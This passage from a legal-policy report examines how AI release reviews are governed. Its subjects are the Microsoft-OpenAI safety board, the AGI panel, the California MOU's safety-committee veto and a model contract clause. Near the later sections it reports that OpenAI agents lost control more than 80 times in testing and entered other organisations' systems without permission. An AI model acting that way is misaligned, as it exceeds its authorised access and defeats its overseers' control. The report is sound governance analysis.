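In the DSB's best-known failure, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, before the model's public launch. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) relays a New Yorker investigation's finding that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

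Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that they had. That admission makes the use of GPT-4 the best-established fact in the story. The claim that Microsoft lacked clearance rests on journalists' accounts. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, also reports that Microsoft lacked the board's approval and that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors about the test. It is less clear who at OpenAI knew at the time. Madhyamam reports both that OpenAI advised against the test and that its leadership did not know about it. Perhaps some staff knew but the directors did not.

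If the DSB's rules had been contract terms, Microsoft could have argued that a limited experiment was not a "first release", since companies often show a new feature to a small share of their users without calling it a launch. The argument is weak because members of the public were typing questions into a live search engine, and even a small test of GPT-4 in Bing looks like downstream deployment. A definition that covered any use by people outside the two companies would have ruled out this argument.

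The test also reversed the roles in the example of the cloud company, where the partner with the servers holds back an impatient developer. Microsoft had the servers and its own product to launch, and because it already had a copy of GPT-4, OpenAI could not stop the test by delaying the model's release. OpenAI could have complained, sued if there was a contract to sue on, or tried to withhold its next model from Microsoft, its main investor and cloud supplier. Neither company has disclosed any penalty against Microsoft.

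### Three features and one approval

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one.

If this is right, the DSB was doing at least part of its job. It had three features to review and had approved one, though it may still have been considering the other two when Altman spoke. The process failed afterwards, when the directors relied on the chief executive to tell them the result. If they believed all three features had been approved, they had no reason to ask whether a launch should wait.

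The evidence is a press summary of a book extract based on insiders' accounts, and neither company has published the DSB's minutes. It is also unclear whether OpenAI released the other two features without approval. A written decision sent directly to the directors of both companies would have corrected the misunderstanding or exposed the deception the same day.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a review?

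In November 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle much longer documents. The release raised the question of when an updated model needs a new review, which any agreement with capability thresholds will eventually face. OpenAI could have called Turbo a variant of a model the DSB had already examined. Someone who disagreed could have answered that longer inputs and newer training data might change what users could do with it.

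The argument, which later came out in court, was mostly about who had told whom that Turbo was exempt. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had sued the company and Microsoft, claiming that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. Several witnesses testified about the DSB at the trial in spring 2026, and some knew much more than others.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had the most direct knowledge. According to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026), Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, Murati answered "no". She also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust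 among*, 2026), which makes it harder to dismiss her as someone looking for a reason to remove him.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had made a similar accusation in a 52-page memo to the independent directors before they fired Altman in November 2023. OpenAI responded through its lawyer, Sarah Eddy, whose questioning of Sutskever under oath in October 2025 considerably weakened the memo's credibility. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he agreed that all the screenshots in the section on the DSB came from Murati. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

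So on this point the memo gives Murati's account secondhand. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) noted that the New Yorker's reporters drew on Sutskever's memos, so their investigation is not fully independent of the memo either. Murati's testimony is good evidence that Altman made the claim and that she did not believe it, but it does not establish that the DSB's rules required a review of Turbo or that OpenAI released Turbo without one.

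According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming Molo's facts, and he estimated that he had earned at least $300,000 from the case. Still, his point also applies to contracts, since skipping a promised review is a breach even if nobody gets hurt.

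The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict is little help in judging the DSB, because jurors could reject Musk's claims about OpenAI's charitable purpose without deciding whether anyone had reviewed Turbo. The two companies best placed to know whether anyone had broken the DSB's rules were both defendants, so neither had much reason to accuse the other.

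### A panel to decide whether AGI has arrived

Microsoft and OpenAI have been more open about a different expert body. Under the agreement they announced in October 2025, an independent panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft (2025) listed what depended on AGI:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
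- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and to offer its models to software developers through the Azure cloud, would last until AGI.

The process works like a release review. An event starts it, outsiders answer a technical question, and the contract sets out what happens as a result. If the answer binds both companies, lawyers would call this expert determination.

Nothing in Microsoft's summary would require OpenAI to delay a launch until the panel had verified that a system was AGI. OpenAI could release a system, declare AGI the next day, and let customers use it while the panel deliberated. If OpenAI never declared AGI, the panel would have nothing to verify. The panel would also be judging whether the system was capable enough to count as AGI, which doesn't establish whether it was safe.

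In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) cites a report that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. The companies said in February 2026 that their definition was unchanged, but they did not publish it. If the profit test was still in force, the panel would have needed financial expertise as much as technical expertise, and a model that helped people build weapons without earning much money would not have counted as AGI.

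The companies wanted outsiders to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI because their financial interests conflicted. Verification would have ended Microsoft's claim to a share of future revenue, so OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to challenge the declaration. In a release review, neither company would have a similar reason to object, because both stood to gain if OpenAI's models launched on time. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake it valued at roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI had promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

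The October terms gave OpenAI the right to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met "requisite capability criteria". This is the closest thing to a release condition in Microsoft's summary. The criteria might keep dangerous models off the internet or stop OpenAI from giving away models Microsoft would rather sell. Microsoft did not explain what the criteria were or who would apply them.

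The companies also agreed on thresholds of computing power for models that Microsoft might build with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, so a court could apply such a limit. Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI came "with appropriate safety guardrails", but its summary did not define "appropriate".

Six months later the companies changed the deal. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. They are right about the payments, and there is no exclusivity left for AGI to end. But the announcement does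 not mention the panel or Microsoft's rights to research methods, which also depended on the panel under the October terms and may still do so until 2030.

Either way, the companies removed most of the panel's role within six months, and Microsoft mentioned no approval from anyone else in its announcement. The companies could do the same to a safety reviewer unless the reviewer or another outsider had a right to object.

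### Does the DSB still operate?

No public document settles this question. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, updated in February 2026, never mentions the DSB. Under the framework, Microsoft's executive officers or their delegates decide whether to deploy a model after staff give them test results and a recommendation. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot reduce enough.

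That might mean Microsoft has brought the whole decision in-house. But the framework mainly covers Microsoft's own frontier models and other companies' models that Microsoft has substantially retrained, so a joint board for OpenAI's models could exist alongside it. The April announcement doesn't mention a board either, but a short post about revenue and cloud services would be unlikely to.

If the DSB still meets, Microsoft has less power to back up a refusal than it had in 2021, because OpenAI can now sell through other clouds. An April term might preserve some of that power. It requires OpenAI to launch its products on Azure first, except where Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support" what they need. If Microsoft were able to host a new model but refused on safety grounds, the exception, read literally, would not apply. OpenAI would still have to launch on Azure first, so Microsoft's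 refusal to host the model would amount to a veto. The companies probably did not intend this, and a court would read the contract itself before relying on a one-line summary.

### Which missing term mattered most?

| | Published text | Duty to wait | Penalty | Party with a reason to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Ethics Board | None | None reported | None reported | DeepMind's founders, whose company Google owned |
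| DSB | A short description by Microsoft | Review before release, but no known promise to wait for approval | None known | Either company, at some cost to the partnership |
| AGI panel, October 2025 terms | A summary, without the definition of AGI | None | None for releasing a model | Both companies, but only over money and technology rights |

Publishing the DSB's rules would probably not have prevented the India test. If OpenAI did advise against it, someone at Microsoft already knew of the objection. Publishing the rules would have mattered more afterwards, because OpenAI's directors could have compared them with what Microsoft did.

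A clear duty to wait would have made the test an obvious breach, and a fixed penalty would have set the amount owed, but OpenAI would still have had to bring a claim. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, so demanding damages over a test from the year before would have been awkward. The most serious gap was therefore that no one could enforce the rules without putting the partnership at risk.

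A more recent dispute also suggests that Microsoft is reluctant to sue OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to use Amazon's chips for some of its work, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. According to Directions on Microsoft, Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal but took no legal action, and Microsoft and OpenAI later amended their contract. If Microsoft did not sue to protect its own cloud business, it seems unlikely to sue over three unfinished safety tests.

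## Can a state enforce a developer's internal safety veto?

Unlike Microsoft, a state attorney general can sue OpenAI without risking an investment or a supply of models. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments about the SSC, the OpenAI committee that can halt a release. California could probably stop OpenAI from abolishing the SSC's veto, but making the committee use it would be much harder.

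### Why OpenAI needed the states

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. By 2025 it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court when one seems to be giving away its assets, so an objection could have delayed the plan. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated and negotiated for a year and a half, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

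The California Attorney General and OpenAI's nonprofit then agreed to a memorandum of understanding (MOU) dated 27 October 2025 (California Attorney General, 2025). The Attorney General promised not to object to the restructuring, provided that OpenAI had given him complete information. In exchange, the nonprofit accepted commitments about how the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, would operate. The MOU therefore has consideration, which the White House pledges lacked.

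### What the SSC can do

Under paragraph 11 of the MOU, the SSC can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model has stayed within the risk thresholds that would otherwise permit release. For example, the SSC could delay a planned OpenAI launch to allow another month of tests.

Under Paragraph 11, however, the SSC must act to stop a release. If nobody tells the committee about a bad result, or it hasn't finished its review by the launch date, OpenAI can release the model. Paragraph 9 may close this gap. It requires the nonprofit and the company to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If every release needs the SSC's approval, OpenAI must wait for the committee's decision. Approval would then be a condition precedent, like the signed certificate in the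 cloud company's contract.

The phrase "an effective approval right" could mean a right with real force, or something that amounts to approval without a formal vote. The right must also be "consistent with current practice", meaning the practice before the restructuring, which only insiders know. A September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board sets out the committee's authority, but OpenAI had not published it by September 2026.

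The nonprofit and the company must give the attorney general the paragraph 9 contract and any material amendments, but they don't have to publish the contract. As of September 2026 OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contract's terms, so outsiders can't tell whether "safety and security" covers every release, a new feature for an old model, or a decision to restart a training run.

Paragraph 8 allows OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily balance shareholders' interests against the public purpose. They therefore cannot argue that they owed shareholders a launch before the end of the quarter, but they can still sincerely believe that a fast launch serves the mission. OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California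 sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). To prove a breach, California would need something like an email in which a director admitted choosing the launch date for the revenue.

### Could OpenAI take the veto away?

Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes:

- a change in who controls the company
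- a change to the company's mission
- a material cut in the rights of the nonprofit's special shares, which let it appoint the company's directors
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

A notice that leaves out material facts does not count, so the 21-day period does not start until the nonprofit supplies them. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change, and the nonprofit has to pay reasonable costs. This gives the state time to seek a court order but no right to refuse the change.

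The SSC's powers are not on that list. Paragraph 11 separately requires "advance notice" of any material change to the committee's authority, but sets no minimum period. Read literally, it would allow OpenAI to weaken the SSC after giving California only a few hours' notice, although moving its head office to Texas would require three weeks' notice.

Removing the SSC's power to halt releases looks like a breach even if OpenAI gives early notice, because under the same paragraph the SSC "has and will continue to have" that power. OpenAI could reply that a duty to give notice of changes makes little sense unless some changes are allowed. A court might reconcile the two provisions by letting OpenAI adjust the committee's procedures but not remove its power to stop a launch.

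Unlike a voluntary pledge, the MOU also does not let OpenAI withdraw on its own. Paragraph 27 requires both parties to consent in writing to end the agreement. A future attorney general could give that consent without asking the public.

### Did OpenAI make promises or representations?

The commitments appear under the heading "Representations", followed immediately by the words "It is therefore agreed". A representation states a fact, while a promise commits someone to future action. Bonta could argue that he dropped his objection because of false information if OpenAI made a false representation in October 2025. But if the representation was true then and OpenAI changed its practice in 2026, he would need a promise to enforce.

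Most of the important paragraphs are worded as promises, since the nonprofit and the company "will enter" a contract and the SSC "will continue to have" its authority. The signatories also confirmed that they could "bind" their parties, and paragraph 24 sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court. A judge would probably conclude that the parties meant to create legal obligations, whatever they called the document.

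Paragraph 8 is weaker. It states that the company's charter "contains" the rule that directors consider only the mission. If the company later deleted the rule, OpenAI could say the statement was true when made. Bonta could answer that, according to the MOU's introduction, he understood that OpenAI would implement the representations as part of the restructuring. A plain promise to keep the rule in the charter would have avoided this argument.

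### What could a judge order?

The MOU sets no penalty, fixed damages or automatic consequence for a breach. If OpenAI launched a model over the SSC's objection, California could ask a judge to declare a breach or order the model withdrawn. Damages would be of little use because the state would struggle to prove how much money an early launch had cost it. Bonta could also argue that a breach frees him to challenge the restructuring, but a judge would be reluctant to undo a transaction that so many investors now rely on.

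The attorney general would also have difficulty suing OpenAI Group PBC, which develops and releases the models, because the MOU is between the attorney general and the nonprofit. A judge could order the nonprofit to enforce its contract with the company or to replace the company's directors. Either would probably take longer than an order against the company itself, and the public would have access to the model in the meantime.

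If the SSC never objected to the launch, California would have to rely mainly on charity law, under which the nonprofit's directors owe duties to its mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a campaign group critical of the deal, argues that attorneys general could intervene if the SSC allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. That is plausible, but courts usually defer to directors who informed themselves and acted in good faith, so California would have to show more than bad judgement about risk.

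Members of the public would have the same trouble suing as the Los Angeles residents in *Martinez*, so they have to persuade the attorney general to act. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the deal because of evidence from Elon Musk's trial against OpenAI. The MOU did not require him to revisit it.

### How does Delaware's agreement differ?

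Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, issued a Statement of No Objection on 28 October 2025. The commitments behind the statement largely match California's, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). They include the mission-only rule for directors and the SSC's power to halt a release even if the risk thresholds would permit it.

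A statement that a state won't object is less clearly a contract than an MOU between two parties. Jennings could still argue that she struck a bargain, since she issued the statement on condition that OpenAI make the commitments. She may not need a contract, because Delaware law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", and also governs the duties of OpenAI's directors. She could sue over a breach of those duties even if a judge decided that the statement was not a contract.

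Having two agreements also makes it harder for OpenAI to escape the commitments. If a new California attorney general agreed to end the MOU, Delaware could still insist on its own version.

### Has the SSC used its power?

Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the SSC, testified at Musk's trial in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said there had been no pushback.

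This is better evidence of a working review than anything public about the Deployment Safety Board. Kolter was under oath, and Not For Private Gain accepted his account as a sign of compliance even though it considers the restructuring a major loss for the public. But little is known about when or why the committee asked for the delays. His description would fit either a two-day delay to a minor product or a two-month delay to a flagship model. Some of the delays may also predate the MOU, since the SSC existed before it was signed. And because OpenAI apparently went along with every request, nobody knows what it would do if a delay became expensive.

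The SSC's members are part-time directors who may need to question a large company about highly technical work. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any dedicated staff to help them, although it had hired people to give away money. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

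The nonprofit seems able to fix the staffing problem itself. Paragraph 13 of the MOU provides for a contract under which the company supplies, free of charge, whatever staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this point, but if the nonprofit never asked for staff, the company has broken no promise, and the complaint would be against the nonprofit's directors for not asking.

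Those directors are mostly the company's directors too. In September 2026, Kolter was the only one who served solely on the nonprofit's board. If that board voted on whether to act against the company, nearly every director voting would also be responsible for the company's decision. OpenAI had recently added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and each runs a business that is an OpenAI customer. The nonprofit also profits when the company grows. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion, and it will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

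Paragraph 14 was meant to reduce the overlap by requiring a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026. OpenAI had not named one when Not For Private Gain reported in September. It also had not published the first annual public report on the company's progress towards its mission, which paragraph 17 requires.

A judge could easily enforce the deadline for the director by comparing two lists of names. The deadline for the report is less clear because paragraph 17 requires one "at least annually" without giving a date. OpenAI could comply and still reveal little about the SSC, since the MOU does not require the report to cover the committee's decisions.

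### What did California sue over?

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the nonprofit and OpenAI Group PBC in the San Francisco Superior Court. The case is about OpenAI's testing of unreleased models, including the tests that led to the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes:

- **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.
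- **Public nuisance.** A public nuisance is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the possible harm from OpenAI's unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

He wants court orders, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

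The penalties could be small. Bonta says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a judge counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, they would owe $400,000 in total. They would owe much more if the judge counted every misleading statement, or every customer who relied on one. Court orders would probably matter more to OpenAI. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported that the suit would force the company to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

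OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports on the incident (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Other laboratories' failures might persuade a judge that the problem is hard to solve, but would not excuse OpenAI if it had falsely described its own precautions. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

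### Why not sue under the MOU?

Neither of California's two claims requires proof that OpenAI broke the MOU, and the complaint's introduction does not mention it. Bonta could still use the MOU as evidence, for example to show what OpenAI had told the state about its own priorities.

The statutes have practical advantages for Bonta because they let him sue OpenAI Group PBC directly, and the Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty. They also fit the facts better, because the Hugging Face attack happened during testing, when a power to halt releases was of little help. Paragraph 9 extends the SSC's oversight to model development, but a claim based on it would raise questions about what the committee knew and whether it had approved the tests, and Bonta would need OpenAI's internal records to answer them.

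Bonta says he has had trouble getting records. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is right, the MOU's provisions on information have not worked very well either. Paragraph 18 requires OpenAI to make senior staff available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter and to provide "timely information about its operations". Bonta might have a claim under that paragraph, though OpenAI could argue that it covers preparation for meetings and not a full investigation.

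The lawsuit does not prove that Bonta thinks the MOU is unenforceable. Florida, which took no part in the 2025 agreements, also relied on consumer protection law and public nuisance when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). State lawyers use these laws often and know how to prove the claims. Bonta also reserved all his rights in the MOU, so he could sue under it later.

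### Can California enforce a published safety framework?

Since January 2026, California has had another way to enforce developers' safety commitments. A state law called SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, without having to show that anyone gave the developer something in exchange for the framework or that the framework misled anyone.

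The developer still writes most of the rules. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, designed to comply with SB 53 and with a European code of practice. Its older Preparedness Framework, which dates from April 2025, remains in effect. Not For Private Gain describes the new document as a "watered-down version" of the old one and identifies four main differences:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
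|---|---|---|
| Models with critical capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyber operations or AI research | OpenAI stops further development | No matching commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and tests of its safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group | It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient | No matching responsibility |
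| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely outside its scope |

Because the second row says "may", OpenAI could release a model without any outside testing and still comply with that part of the newer framework, while ignoring the older one. SB 53 gives developers a reason to use such wording, because each firm commitment in the statutory framework creates another possible violation. A developer can also revise its framework without the state's consent, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The MOU is much harder to change but has no comparable penalty.

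Keeping the broader framework public still carries some legal risk for OpenAI. The company had said it would update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached a critical capability level, but it then designated its Astra model as critical in cyber operations without doing so. Even if SB 53 did not cover that lapse, Bonta could argue under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI had misled the public about its precautions. His November complaint already alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

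SB 53 could also make the SSC's veto easier to enforce. The Preparedness Framework does not reflect the committee's power under the MOU to halt a release. If OpenAI promised in the framework required by SB 53 not to release a covered model until the SSC had approved it in writing, Bonta could seek a penalty for launching without approval, without having to interpret "effective approval right" or sue through the nonprofit. OpenAI has little commercial reason to make this promise voluntarily, but Bonta could ask for it in a settlement.

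## How is a staged review clause drafted?

A promise to wait for a committee's written approval doesn't specify which models need approval, when the review starts, what the committee has to see, or what happens if it never answers. Two companies that write their own review clause have to settle these points before either knows what the model can do.

The example in this section is invented. Developer D builds AI models, and distributor P sells access to them to business customers. Their contract puts each new model through this timetable:

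| Days | Step |
|---|---|
| 0–14 | Capability tests, which measure what the model can do |
| 15–30 | Safeguard tests, which measure how well D's protections stop misuse |
| 31–45 | A joint committee of D and P reads the results and decides |
| 46–50 | If the committee is deadlocked, one named executive from each company tries to settle it |
| 51–55 | The safety committees of both boards try |
| 56–65 | A neutral specialist makes a binding decision (expert determination) |
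| 65 | Long-stop date: the review ends even if nobody has decided |

The steps from day 46 onwards form an escalation clause, which sends a disagreement up through named decision-makers within set times. Annex A lists the tests and their limits, Annex B the evidence D must hand over, and Annex C the people who may use the model during the review.

### Which models does it cover?

Suppose the contract covers only "D's next flagship model, Model 5". D could release the same system as Model 4.9. It could put Model 5 through the review, fine-tune it on chemistry papers (that is, train it further on a narrower set of material) and sell the result as a separate product. Or a subsidiary could release it, since the subsidiary promised P nothing. A stronger definition goes by what a system can do and who controls it:

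> "Covered Model" means any model, under any name, that D or a company under its control develops and that meets a threshold in Annex A. It includes any version that D has changed by further training, new tools or looser safeguards.

Drug companies use a similar technique. Crescent Biopharma's *License and Collaboration Agreement* (2026) with the Chinese company Sichuan Kelun-Biotech classifies a compound by whether it has a meaningful affinity for a given biological target, whatever the compound is called. It excludes compounds that bind to the target incidentally, unless a company knowingly develops them for that purpose. D and P shouldn't copy this exception, because a model that D trained to write software may turn out to be good at hacking it, and the danger is the same whether or not D intended it.

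Crescent is also responsible for the acts of its affiliates, sublicensees and subcontractors as if they were its own. P should ask D for the same promise, because otherwise D could license the model to another company and let that company release it.

The definition is so broad that a small weekly update could set off a 65-day review. For minor changes, D and P could agree on a short check in which D reruns the ten quickest tests and P has five business days to demand a full review. The GPT-4 Turbo dispute is a good reason to give P that choice, because D will nearly always think a change is minor.

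Internal deployment needs its own sentence. D can't accept a ban on all internal use, because testing a model is internal use, but it could accept a narrower one:

> D will not give a Covered Model access to the internet or to D's own code until the capability tests are complete, except inside the test environment described in Annex C.

P may not press for this, because it earns nothing from models that D keeps to itself. A state has more reason to care about those models, so OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General covers "model development and deployment".

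### What starts the clock?

A trigger is the event or test result that starts a review or moves it to a stricter stage. "D will begin a review when it determines that a model poses a serious new risk" is a weak trigger, since D can put off its conclusion until after the launch or skip the test that would force it. P would do better with several triggers that D doesn't control alone:

> D will deliver the evidence in Annex B within ten days of the earliest of these events: D finishes a training run above the computing threshold in Annex A; anyone records a score above a limit in Annex A; D sets a release date; or P requests a review in writing and gives reasons.

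A trigger based on computing power can miss a capable small model trained on a large model's answers, because that training may take little computing power. A trigger based on test scores works only if somebody runs the tests, so the developer must also promise to run them at stated points in training. A trigger based on setting a release date catches any systems the other two miss, though rather late.

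Annex A should also allow replacement tests, or the review could fail as Auris's 510(k) milestone did. Crescent and Kelun define the FDA to include "any successor entity", and D and P could similarly add "or any replacement that the evaluator designates" after the name of each test.

The evidence comes next. If D promises only "reasonable notice and relevant safety information", it can send a flattering summary, or 4,000 unsorted files on a Friday night, and announce that the clock is running. A stronger clause starts the clock when P has what it needs:

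> Day 0 is the day on which P has received every item in Annex B. If P names no missing item within three business days, the evidence counts as complete, unless D knowingly left something out.

Annex B might list access to the exact version D wants to release, all test results including failed and abandoned runs, known incidents, and changes since the last review. A named officer of D would sign a statement that D had held back nothing it knew to be important. If D alters the model on day 20, P is reviewing a version D no longer plans to release, so D has to repeat the affected tests.

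Even complete evidence is hard to absorb if P sees all of it for the first time on day 0. *Contracting for Innovation* (Gilson, Sabel and Scott, 2009) describes a 1999 agreement in which the drug companies Warner-Lambert and Ligand promised to disclose discoveries promptly and to report every month on the compounds they were studying. D could likewise send P monthly reports during training.

### When is a stage finished, and what counts as a pass?

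"D will conduct capability and safeguard tests before release" would let D run both sets at once over a weekend. The order matters because the capability tests show what the safeguards have to stop. If the model proves good at finding software flaws on day 12, the testers should spend days 15 to 30 trying to talk it into an attack. D and P could write:

> D will not start the safeguard tests until P has the full results of the capability tests. A test is complete when D has run every question in it on the submitted version and delivered the results.

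Without the second sentence, D could stop at question 600 of 1,000 on day 14 and call the stage finished.

The committee then needs a standard for its decision. "The committee will approve a model that is acceptably safe" is open to abuse from both sides. D could argue that a rival has just released something worse. P could refuse because it would rather sell the rival's model, and call that a safety judgement. A tighter version might read:

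> The committee will approve release only if every result is within its Annex A limit and no member has shown, in writing and with evidence, that a risk the tests did not measure exceeds the level in Annex A. It will disregard launch dates, sales and competitors' releases. It will refuse release if the evidence is inconclusive.

The clause needs both numerical limits and judgement, because limits alone would encourage D to train the model to pass the listed tests, and judgement alone would leave the companies arguing about what "safe" means. The last sentence puts the burden of persuasion on D, which matters most for rare and severe harms, where the evidence is often inconclusive. D will probably fight that sentence harder than any other. It could fairly ask P to say which question the evidence leaves open, so that P can't call evidence "inconclusive" simply because it wants to refuse.

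### What can D do while it waits?

A standstill is a promise not to take a named step while a review or dispute is under way. The obvious wording is "D will not release the model during the review", and D could get round it by withdrawing the model from the review and launching the next day. It could also offer a "preview" to 500 chosen customers and deny that this was a release. Microsoft could have made a similar argument about its GPT-4 test in India. P might ask for this instead:

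> From the first trigger until the committee, the executives, the safety committees or the expert approves release in writing, neither party will make the Covered Model available to anyone outside D except the testers in Annex C. This restriction covers trials, previews and publication of the model's weights. Withdrawing the model from review does not end the restriction.

The clause binds both parties because P may hold a copy of the model, as Microsoft did. It also covers releases through D's own website and other distributors. P should add a separate condition that it has no duty to distribute the model before approval. Any sum payable for an early release would go in another clause.

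The standstill needs an exception for emergencies. Suppose customers are already using Model 4 when D discovers that a simple trick makes it reveal other customers' data. D has a corrected version, and making everyone wait 65 days for it would do more harm than good. But if D may release early "where urgent circumstances require", a competitor's launch on Tuesday will look urgent. A narrower exception could be:

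> D may replace a released model before the review ends if that model poses an imminent risk of serious harm, the replacement adds no new capability, and switching off the model or the faulty feature would not remove the risk. P's safety officer or the expert must first agree. Permission lasts 14 days. Lost sales and competitors' releases are not emergencies.

Many of D's requests will fail the third requirement, because switching off a model usually removes the risk. D could still argue that a shutdown would harm a hospital that depends on the model, so the contract might let the expert weigh that harm too.

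Someone has to answer the request quickly. The American Arbitration Association (2025) publishes a model clause for life sciences disputes that lets the parties request an oral hearing and an immediate oral recommendation in an emergency. The reviewer then puts the recommendation in writing within ten days. D and P could use the same procedure, but their contract should state that either party can request the hearing alone. If both had to request it, P could block the exception by refusing to join the request.

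### Who may know about the review, and who may change it?

A standard confidentiality clause ("Each party will keep the other's information confidential") can stop P from getting help. P's engineers might want to show a worrying result to an outside biologist, and D could refuse. Crescent and Kelun treat even the existence of their agreement as confidential, and an outsider can attend their committee only if the other company approves and the outsider accepts confidentiality duties. That is reasonable for a drug partnership, but in a safety review it would give D a veto over P's advisers. P could ask for:

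> P may share review information without D's consent with the expert, its board's safety committee, the evaluators in Annex C and any authority with power to investigate. P may state publicly that a review ended without approval.

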